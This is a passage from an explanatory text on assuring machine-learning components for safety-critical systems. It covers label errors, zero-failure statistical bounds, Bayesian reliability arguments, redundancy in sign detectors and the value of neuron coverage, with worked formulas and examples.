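Expert authorship doesn't prevent errors either. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI systems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in Tier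 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on a news aggregator.

Label errors often leave model rankings unchanged because every model is evaluated on the same flawed test set. A safety case needs the error rate itself, which is much more sensitive to label errors.

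### The effect on a measured error rate

Suppose a detector gives one of two answers, "stop sign" or "no stop sign". Its true error rate is *p*, a share *e* of the test labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The test records an error in two situations:

- the detector is wrong and the label is right, with probability *p*(1 − *e*)
- the detector is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)*e*.

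If both are wrong, they give the same answer, because there are only two, and the test records a success. Therefore

observed error = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

With a label error of 3.3%, the average that Northcutt and colleagues found, the formula gives these results:

| True error of the detector | Observed error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30% |
| 0.1% | 3.39% |
| 0.2% | 3.49% |
| 1% | 4.23% |

If 3.3% of the labels in a 10,000-image test set are wrong, a detector that makes one error in a thousand will have about 339 recorded errors, and a detector with twice that error rate will have about 349. Chance alone can easily move either count by 30. A larger test set would reduce the chance variation relative to the error counts, but developers would still have to separate the detector's errors from the labellers'.

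In principle they can do so by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (observed error − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

This requires knowing *e* very precisely. With an observed error of 3.39%, the detector's true error is about 0.1% if *e* is 3.3%, but about 0.2% if *e* is 3.2%. To know *e* to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, auditors would have to check about 490,000 randomly chosen labels without making any mistakes. A test set with 3.3% label errors therefore can't support a claim of one error in a thousand, however many images it contains.

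Developers can call the observed figure cautious only if the label errors are independent of the detector's mistakes. In that case, the label errors make the detector look worse than it is.

### When the model learns the labellers' mistakes

Suppose the labellers systematically leave out the hand-held stop signs that road workers use. If the same people label both the development and test data, the detector can learn to ignore them, and the test will count this as correct.

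Here is an invented test of 10,000 images in which 330 labels are wrong and the detector repeats 80% of those errors:

| Label | Detector | Images | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9,660 | Success |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Error |
| Wrong | Right | 66 | Error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 264 | Success |

The observed error is 76 in 10,000 (0.76%), while the true error is 274 in 10,000 (2.74%). In a two-class test, the observed error is lower than the true error whenever the model repeats more than half of the label errors.

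Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors on KITTI's original labels and on the new ones, using average precision, where 100 is perfect. RT-DETR-L, fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. They describe model rankings as largely stable across their four datasets, but KITTI is a clear exception.

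Some of that fall occurred because the fine-tuned detector learned to leave out objects that KITTI's makers had chosen not to label. That is reasonable if nobody needs those objects, but the original score would be badly misleading for a car that has to react to them.

Many public chest X-ray datasets use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models can learn the label errors in such a dataset and score well against them, then fail when radiologists judge the results. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) audits labels assigned under a rule that treats any finding the report doesn't mention as absent. A radiologist may not mention an enlarged heart that everyone treating the patient already knows about, and the rule would label that heart as normal. The project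 had radiologists relabel 14,200 examinations from the images before anyone trained a model on them.

### What counts as the right answer

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Google's system looked for in Thailand, on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retinal specialists grade the same images separately. They then compared two ways of combining the grades: majority vote, and adjudication, in which the specialists discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

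The specialists individually missed between 18% and 26% of the images with moderate or worse disease according to the adjudicated grades, while their majority vote missed 11.9%.

AMLAS cites this study as showing a 30% relative reduction in the same model's errors when adjudicated labels replaced majority-vote labels. The AUCs that Krause and colleagues tabulate for moderate or worse disease don't show such a reduction:

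| Model | Majority vote | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model, sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final model scored the same under both standards, and the earlier versions scored worse under adjudication. A safety case that repeats the 30% figure should specify the measure of error. The table supports the more modest conclusion that changing the reference labels can change a model's score even if the model stays the same, and that better labels can lower the score.

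A specialist also examined 193 images on which a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the adjudicated grade. In 36% of them the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, which can produce the same false lesion in image after image. A careful second look can correct both kinds of error.

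The grading scale did not resolve other disagreements, such as whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists settled many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions, but three other specialists might have agreed on different ones. In such cases the "ground truth" is partly a decision, and a model's error rate measures how often the model departs from that decision.

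Some disagreements can be settled with evidence from outside the photograph. For macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, the specialists used fatty deposits as a substitute sign. Some had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre and others within one. Discussion made them consistent, but a three-dimensional scan would have been better evidence of whether the retina was swollen. Developers who can't agree whether a distant red shape is a stop sign can send someone to the junction to check.

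A claim about accuracy should therefore state who produced the reference labels, which definitions they used and how they resolved disagreements.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have several people label each example. If three labellers each mislabel 5% of images in a two-class task, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.7% of images, at three times the cost. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on the class of every object, or about 700,000 answers for the 63,348 objects in their version of KITTI. They kept the spread of answers as a "soft label", which is a sensible way to record real ambiguity.

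The new labels still missed 11.6% of KITTI's visible objects, because labellers only judged objects that somebody had already marked. Showing labellers a proposed answer can also sway them. For kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, labellers chose the proposed class about 17 percentage points more often than they did without a proposal, although there was no such effect for KITTI.

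Agreement statistics measure how far labellers differ. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 10% of images as diseased. By chance they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of images. If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Krause and colleagues cite kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 between graders in earlier retinal studies. A low kappa is good evidence of slips or unclear definitions, but a high kappa is weaker evidence of accuracy because labellers can make the same mistake, such as both skipping hand-held signs.

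Experts can estimate the label error rate directly by rechecking a random sample of labels and using a binomial bound to turn the number of errors into an upper limit on the rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of labels are wrong, they must check about 3,000 and find no errors. The ImageNet experts took 67 seconds per image, so 3,000 labels would take one person about 56 hours. That is practical for a safety-critical system, but the auditors must themselves be almost perfect, and the ImageNet experts, at least two of whom reviewed each image, initially agreed on only 77% of the images. A poorly chosen sample can also lead to a significant misjudgement of quality, as *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026), a paper on railway data, warns.

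Confident learning takes less work because people check only the flagged labels. Jöckel and colleagues use it as evidence in their example safety argument, with a template for recording how many suspected errors the team checked and how many it corrected. This record shows that the team removed some errors, but it gives no upper bound on how many remain. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares the method with a human review of scanned documents that took seven people about two years. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because its model had learned the labellers' systematic errors and predicted them with high confidence.

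Developers can also find label errors efficiently by re-examining every case in which the model and the label disagree. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% overall. Verification teams that search for images on which a model fails should expect to collect label errors too, and should relabel those images before calling them difficult.

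Checking only the images where the model and the label disagree works well if their mistakes are independent. With a true error of 0.1% and a label error of 3.3%, both would be wrong on about one image in 30,000. But the procedure is seriously biased if the model has learned the labellers' mistakes. In the invented test above, the developers would review the 76 recorded errors, correct 66 labels, and use the remaining 10 errors to report an error rate of 0.1%, when the detector's true error rate is 2.7%.

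Published work also leaves some labels unchecked. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of screening in Thailand, accepted any grade that the model and the regional grader agreed on if specialists had not adjudicated the image. Any mistake they shared would count as correct for both. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of document reading, acknowledges that its overall label error rate is unmeasured, because its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong.

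Developers can fill the gap by also checking a random sample of the images where the label and the detector agree. In the invented test, the label and the detector agree on 9,924 images, and both are wrong on 264 of them. A random sample of 200 would contain about five of these shared mistakes, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. Reviewers must work from a written definition that includes hand-held signs, and they shouldn't see the label or the detector's answer before judging an image.

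## From test results to a failure rate

Developers who trust their labels can sample stop signs as the car will encounter them, run the detector on the sample, count the misses and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. They can do this instead of arguing about relevance, completeness and balance one by one. A truly random sample contains fog, snow and branches in roughly the right proportions, even if nobody thought to list them. Developers can then put a number in the safety case where AMLAS uses the word "sufficient".

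### The zero-failure bound

If a detector fails on a share *p* of inputs, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a limit with 95% confidence, developers find the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about ln 20, or 3.0, and the limit is

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Ten thousand tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate above the limit had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the detector meets the limit. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

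An overall limit of 0.03% would allow the detector to miss every sign in a condition that accounts for 0.03% of signs. Developers who want a limit for each condition need far more tests. To show that the failure rate in one cell is below 1%, they need 299 tests without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The 1,728 cells in the AMLAS example would therefore need 516,672 tests.

Even then, developers couldn't claim that the failure rate is below 1% in every cell. If the detector failed on 1% of inputs in every cell, about 86 of the 1,728 cells would pass all their tests by chance. To claim that with 95% confidence for all the cells at once, they would need 1,040 tests per cell, or about 1.8 million in total.

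### What the calculation assumes

The test images must come from the operating distribution. Suppose 0.1% of the stop signs a car meets are hand-held signs at roadworks, and the 10,000 test images include none. The detector could miss every hand-held sign, and its failure rate would then be 0.1% or more, over three times the limit. A random sample would have contained about ten of them. Reweighting can't fix this, because the test has no results for those signs. AMLAS's verification data are also unsuitable for this calculation, because they over-represent difficult cases.

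The tests must also be independent, and video frames seldom are. Suppose 10,000 frames come from 100 drives, 100 from each, and the correlation between results within a drive is 0.5. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which here is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The frames are worth about 10,000 / 50.5 = 198 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. Extracting more frames from the same drives barely helps, because the total cannot exceed 200 independent tests. Ten frames from each of 1,000 drives would be worth about 1,800.

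The 0.5 is only an illustration. Developers can't estimate the real figure from tests that all pass, because those results don't show how failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the clustering as a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed.

The labels must also be right. If 3.3% of them are wrong, a detector with a perfect score has repeated every labelling mistake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a further problem with data from real driving. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, nobody knows whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and an inaccurate simulation can produce a wrong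 label.

Developers must not use the test set to choose the model. Suppose they train 20 versions of the detector, each with a true failure rate of 0.04%, and test them all on the same 10,000 images. Each version has about a 2% chance of a perfect score. If the versions fail on different images, the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is about 31%. Developers who report only that version will claim a failure rate below 0.03%, when its true rate is 0.04%.

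They can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, which doubles the limit to about 6/*n*. The correction works if they trained all 20 without seeing the test results. If they looked at the misses and retrained the detector to fix them, no correction this simple exists, and they need new images. Hiding the verification data from the developers, as AMLAS requires, prevents this problem only until a model fails. If the developers then submit another model and the verifiers test it on the same images, the verifiers are again using one set of images to choose among successive versions.

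The limit applies only to the tested version of the detector, and only while its operating environment stays the same. Retraining produces a different network, which may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. The environment can also change, for example when a country redesigns its road signs.

### Putting a price on broken assumptions

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) turns some of these problems into terms in a formula. Its example is a stop-sign detector for public streets in Germany. A failure occurs when the detector misses a sign and gives the car no warning that it might be wrong. The statistical evidence must show with 99.99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%. With 100,000 test images and no other problems, the detector can miss up to 148 signs and still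 meet this target.

Their argument can be written as

failure rate ≤ (*t* + *e*)(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*) + *o*(1 − *g*)

where

- *t* is the upper limit on the miss rate from the test
- *e* is the share of wrong labels
- *o* is the share of use outside the intended scope, such as driving in France
- *d* is the share of misses that a runtime monitor catches
- *g* is the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects.

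(The published version omits a term that is too small to matter here.) The first half covers use within the scope, and the second covers use outside it. Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails outside its scope, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything it wasn't designed for. They also assume that every wrong label hides a real miss. The table adds one factor at a time.

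| Factor added | Highest *t* that meets the target |
|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| GPS detects most driving abroad, 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of labels are wrong | 0.15% |

This makes different kinds of evidence comparable. For example, relabelling the test set could relax the test requirement by up to 0.1 percentage points, while the GPS check relaxes it by about 0.04. The formula also shows that testing is pointless if 3.3% of the labels are wrong, the average that Northcutt and colleagues found, because no test result could then meet a target of 0.2%.

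The inputs vary in quality, though. The 30% is a cautious statistical limit based on a hypothetical monitor that caught 85 of about 200 misses. The 0.05% relies partly on expert judgement, and Kläs and colleagues want this estimate to be pessimistic and to rise over time as roads and signs change. They doubt that developers should claim any numerical credit for more advanced out-of-scope detectors, because no representative sample exists for measuring them.

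The formula may also overstate how many misses the monitor catches. A detector that has learned the labellers' mistakes will probably be confident when it repeats one, so a monitor that looks for uncertainty won't catch the miss. If the monitor catches none of the misses hidden by wrong labels, the last figure in the table falls from 0.15% to about 0.11%. A sign that the labellers skipped may not count as a wrong label, because the test needs only images labelled as stop signs, and an image whose only sign was skipped would never enter it. The formula has no term for a biased or incomplete test set, which Kläs and colleagues leave to future work.

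### Weighting local robustness by use

A test on 10,000 images checks 10,000 points in an enormous space, and a network can classify an image correctly but misclassify an almost identical one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reliability model based on testing the neighbourhood of each point as well.

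They divide the space of inputs into very small cells, each narrower than the smallest distance between two examples with different correct answers. All the inputs in a cell should then have the same correct answer. For each cell they estimate two quantities. The first is the chance that the next input falls in the cell, which comes from the operational profile, a description of how often each input occurs in use. The second is the share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong, which they estimate by sampling slightly altered inputs. The failure rate is

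(chance of cell 1 × error rate in cell 1) + … + (chance of cell *m* × error rate in cell *m*)

This is the same weighting as in the earlier calculation for day and night driving, with far smaller cells.

Dong and colleagues tried the model on points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimated a failure rate of 0.49%. Giving every cell equal weight would have lowered the estimate to 0.30%, because the network made most of its mistakes in a part of the square where inputs were common. The error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%.

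That last figure is hard to reconcile with the first, because if the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate and the model's result estimate the same quantity. The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the difference. When a cell contains no labelled data, Dong and colleagues treat the result of a vote among the network's own predictions as the correct answer. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote is wrong too, and the cell counts as almost free of errors. The model therefore mainly measures how consistent the network is in empty cells, which does not show that it is correct there.

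Images would produce far too many cells, so the method needs further approximations to handle them. For an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each image from 256 × 256 × 3 numbers to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. The method still needs representative data because it assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false, since developers often balance their training data.

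The reliability model does discourage developers from pursuing robustness alone. When researchers trained a ground robot's traffic-sign detector on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, its average precision fell from 0.98 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the reliability model, such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

### Failure rates too low to test

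The 3/*n* rule requires an impractical amount of testing when the target failure rate is very low. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand systems running at once. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, published the classic arguments that testing alone can't establish such low rates.

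Self-driving cars face the same limit. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 traffic fatalities per 100 million miles driven. A RAND study calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Showing a fatality rate 100 times lower would take 27.5 billion miles.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reply in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that developers seldom begin with no evidence. A Bayesian calculation combines what they believed before the test with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. An assessor might state only that the car has a 90% chance of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses whichever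 set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the car.

In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief is all on a car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. After 69 million miles without a fatality, the odds are

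9 × 0.99 / 0.47 ≈ 19

where 0.99 is the chance that the safe car has no fatality in that distance and 0.47 is the chance for the unsafe one. The assessor therefore needs only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. With 10% prior confidence in place of 90%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

The 0.47 is also the main reason for caution, because it means a car that just misses the target would pass this test nearly half the time. Most of the final confidence was therefore there before the test began. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* presents the method as a way to reduce testing to a feasible amount, but only for assessors who already have relatively high confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, accepts that for ultra-high reliability the other evidence would have to support very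 strong prior beliefs. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal of being 100 times safer, however much clean driving the car does.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. An AMLAS data argument could also contribute, but it concludes that the data are "sufficient", and no established method converts that conclusion into a 90% probability.

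The method can also handle a new version of the car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is at least as safe. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the assessor's belief about how the two compare is weaker than the evidence about the old version was. Developers who retrain every month would therefore need very good evidence that each update doesn't make the car less safe.

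Whether further successes can restore confidence after a failure can depend on whether the developers recorded the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum only for the combined failure rate. If the developers recorded a failure but not its type, a finite number of further successes restores the lost confidence. But if they recorded that it was a false alarm, confidence drops to zero and stays there however many successes follow. This is because, in the worst case, the assessor had believed that a good monitor's rare failures would all be missed dangers, so a single false alarm rules out a good monitor.

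That result is extreme, but it shows that leaving details out of the data can make a safety claim look stronger. Assessors can avoid this effect by justifying in advance a small minimum rate for each type of failure. Either way, developers should record the type of every failure, because for a stop-sign detector the two types have very different consequences.

### Asking less of the component

Engineers can also design the system to tolerate more errors from the component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilot is still the main safeguard, so a failure of the warning counts as minor and is permitted once per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides that allowance among the possible causes and the expected number of signs, which gives the sign detector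 a limit of 2 failures in 10,000.

A network could hardly meet that limit on single images. But the camera takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If misses are independent and the network misses a share *m* of images, the probability of failure is

the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *m*^*i* × (1 − *m*)^(12 − *i*)

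where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. With *m* = 10%, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. The highest permissible value of *m* is about 12.4%. A network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Lowering the threshold from six detections to five would allow the network to miss the sign in up to 17.7% of images, but it would also cause more false warnings. If the network falsely detected a sign in 10% of images and those errors were independent, the change would make a false confirmation about eight times as likely. Pai considers only missed signs and leaves false detections to later work.

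The weak point is again the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose 0.5% of signs are so dirty that the network misses them in all 12 images, and it misses the other signs in 9.5% of images. Its overall miss rate is still about 10%, so it meets the requirement for single images, but the system fails on at least 0.5% of signs, which is 25 times the limit. The same problem can affect runtime monitors and the driverless train's two channels.

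Pai recognises that images from one approach are correlated. He uses the binomial formula only to set the requirements, and warns that engineers can't use it to verify them. He calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to measure the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. To check the limit that matters for safety, they have to test whole approaches to signs, counting the 12 images from each approach as one test. By the 3/*n* rule, they need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

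## Neuron coverage as a measure of test data

Statistical testing needs so many examples partly because it counts only right and wrong answers and ignores everything inside the network. Neuron coverage is an attempt to learn more from each test by measuring which neurons, the network's small computing units, become active. It counts neurons instead of lines of code because code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The rationale is that a test set that leaves half the neurons inactive has left much of what the network learned untested.

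A percentage like this would be convenient in a safety case because developers can calculate it without labels and without relying on a list of operating conditions that may have gaps. Researchers have spent nine years checking whether a higher percentage means a better test set.

### How to calculate it

Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and produces one number as its output. Some layers of a network produce much larger numbers than others, so testers rescale the outputs within each layer. For every image, the layer's strongest neuron then has a scaled output of 1 and its weakest has 0:

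scaled output = (output − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer)

They choose a threshold *t* and count the neurons that exceed it:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose scaled output exceeds *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Two well-known papers misprint the formula for neuron coverage, requiring a neuron to exceed the threshold for *all* test inputs instead of at least one. They are *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the measure and uses "at least one" in its text, and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Taken literally, their formula would mean that adding images to a test set could never raise its coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct version.

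Here are invented scaled outputs for a network with a single layer of six neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

Image A covers four of the six neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 and one (17%) at a threshold of 0.75. Harel-Canada and colleagues get the same two figures in their own six-neuron example. Adding image B raises the coverage to five neurons (83%) at the lower threshold and three (50%) at the higher one. The misprinted formula would instead give 50% and 0%.

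The threshold also strongly affects coverage in real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of sets of 100 images on eight networks, and the average fell from 85.6% with a threshold of 0 to 22.8% with 0.2, 4.8% with 0.5 and 1.2% with 0.75. A data requirement such as "at least 80% neuron coverage" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the threshold, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

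### DeepXplore's case for the measure

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to find inputs on which networks fail, without paying people to label them. It relies on differential testing, which means giving the same input to several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore starts with an image that all the networks classify alike and alters it in small steps to increase

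(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

The first two terms push the chosen network towards a different answer from the rest, and the last raises neuron coverage. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. Constraints keep the alterations fairly realistic, for example by allowing DeepXplore only to brighten or darken the whole image. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

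DeepXplore found thousands of such disagreements among fifteen networks, but it can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently, but networks built by different teams can still learn from the same data. Three stop-sign detectors trained on labels that leave out hand-held signs would probably all ignore those signs.

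The case for neuron coverage as a measure of test data starts by comparing it with code coverage. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code for all fifteen networks but, with a threshold of 0.75, covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of test thoroughness. It is harder to maximize, but a measure can vary without being informative. For example, the number of different file sizes in a folder of test images would also start low and rise as developers added images.

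Another of their experiments gives better support. In a network with 268 neurons, each digit activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. A test set containing only eights would therefore tend to have lower neuron coverage than one containing all ten digits. This does give information about the data, though developers with labelled images can get it more easily by counting the labels.

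Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore on MNIST with and without the coverage term. Including it raised neuron coverage by one or two percentage points and what they call the diversity of the generated images by 7% to 30%, but reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. They measured diversity as the distance between each altered image and its original. DeepXplore could change only the lighting in this experiment, so a greater distance mostly means a bigger change in brightness.

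### Finer measures

Later researchers divided neuron outputs more finely, or compared them with the outputs that the training data produced.

| Measure | What a high score requires of the test set |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Outputs in most of the *k* equal sections of each neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs above and below the training range for many neurons |
| Top-*k* coverage | Many neurons that are among the *k* strongest in their layer for at least one input |
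| Condition-style criteria | Pairs of inputs in which switching one neuron, and no other in its layer, switches a neuron in the next layer |
| Surprise coverage | Inputs at many different distances from the training data, judged by neuron outputs |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | Neuron outputs that vary widely, separately and together |

For example, if a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data and *k* is 5, each section is 2 wide. Test outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 9 fall in three of the five sections, so *k*-multisection coverage for that neuron is 60%. An output of 11 would count towards boundary coverage instead, because it lies above the training range. Such an output may come from a dangerous rare case or from an image that no camera would ever produce.

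The condition-style criteria adapt a DO-178C requirement for the most critical aircraft software. Engineers must show that each condition in a decision, such as "the car is towing a trailer", can change the outcome by itself.

Surprise coverage is based on surprise adequacy, a score for how unusual an input's neuron outputs are compared with those for the training data. Testers divide the range of scores into intervals and count how many contain at least one test input.

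Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC) in 2023 to avoid thresholds and intervals altogether. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out how it works. For neurons *i* and *j* with outputs *oᵢ* and *oⱼ*, the covariance over the test set is

cov(*i*, *j*) = average of (*oᵢ* − mean of *oᵢ*) × (*oⱼ* − mean of *oⱼ*)

It is large and positive if the two neurons rise and fall together, and near zero if their outputs are unrelated. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output is spread. A layer with *m* neurons scores

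(1/*m*²) × the sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over every *i* and *j*

and NLC is the total over all layers. Yuan and colleagues wrote eight requirements for a good coverage measure, including that it should have no settings to choose, and NLC was the only measure that met them all.

### What an inactive neuron means

Developers can infer from high neuron coverage that a test set is good only if neuron activity corresponds to learned behaviour, tests that exercise more behaviour find more faults, and those faults matter in use.

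Pei and colleagues support the link to behaviour by citing evidence that each neuron tends to detect a separate feature of the input, such as a nose or a wheel. They acknowledge that people can't always match a neuron to a recognisable feature.

The MNIST results show how hard it is to interpret a gap in coverage. The smallest network has 52 neurons, so coverage of 57.7% means that 22 of them never exceeded the threshold in 10,000 images. Yet the network classified 98.3% of those images correctly. An engineer can't read an inactive neuron the way they would read an unexecuted branch of code, and the neuron may still be in use. Outputs are scaled relative to the strongest neuron in the layer, so a neuron with a scaled output of 0.5 could contribute to every answer and never count as covered.

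Full neuron coverage is also hard to interpret. DeepXplore reached 100% on each of the three digit networks in about seven seconds, starting from nine images. The test apparently used the easier threshold of 0, and Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Still, a safety case could report 100% neuron coverage for test data that contained only variations on nine handwritten digits.

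Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of neuron states. The six-neuron network has 2⁶ = 64 patterns of active and inactive neurons, but two images could be enough to cover all six neurons. In combinatorial testing terms, this is a weaker form of 1-way coverage, which would normally require each neuron to be inactive at least once as well as active. A fault that appears only when neurons 2 and 5 are active and neuron 4 is inactive could easily go unnoticed.

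### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this link. They began with two standard methods for producing adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. They added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across the neurons in a layer, and varied its weight to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, with different levels of neuron coverage. They counted a successful attack as a detected defect.

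Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. The two strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, as it did in 44 of 64 results, and it pushed the networks' answers towards particular classes.

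Some of this follows from the experiment's design, because the added term competes with the attack for the same small alterations. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight, and an unrelated term, such as one that rewarded bluer images, might have had a similar effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, the use Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about, but weaker evidence about developers who only measure the coverage of photographs they already have.

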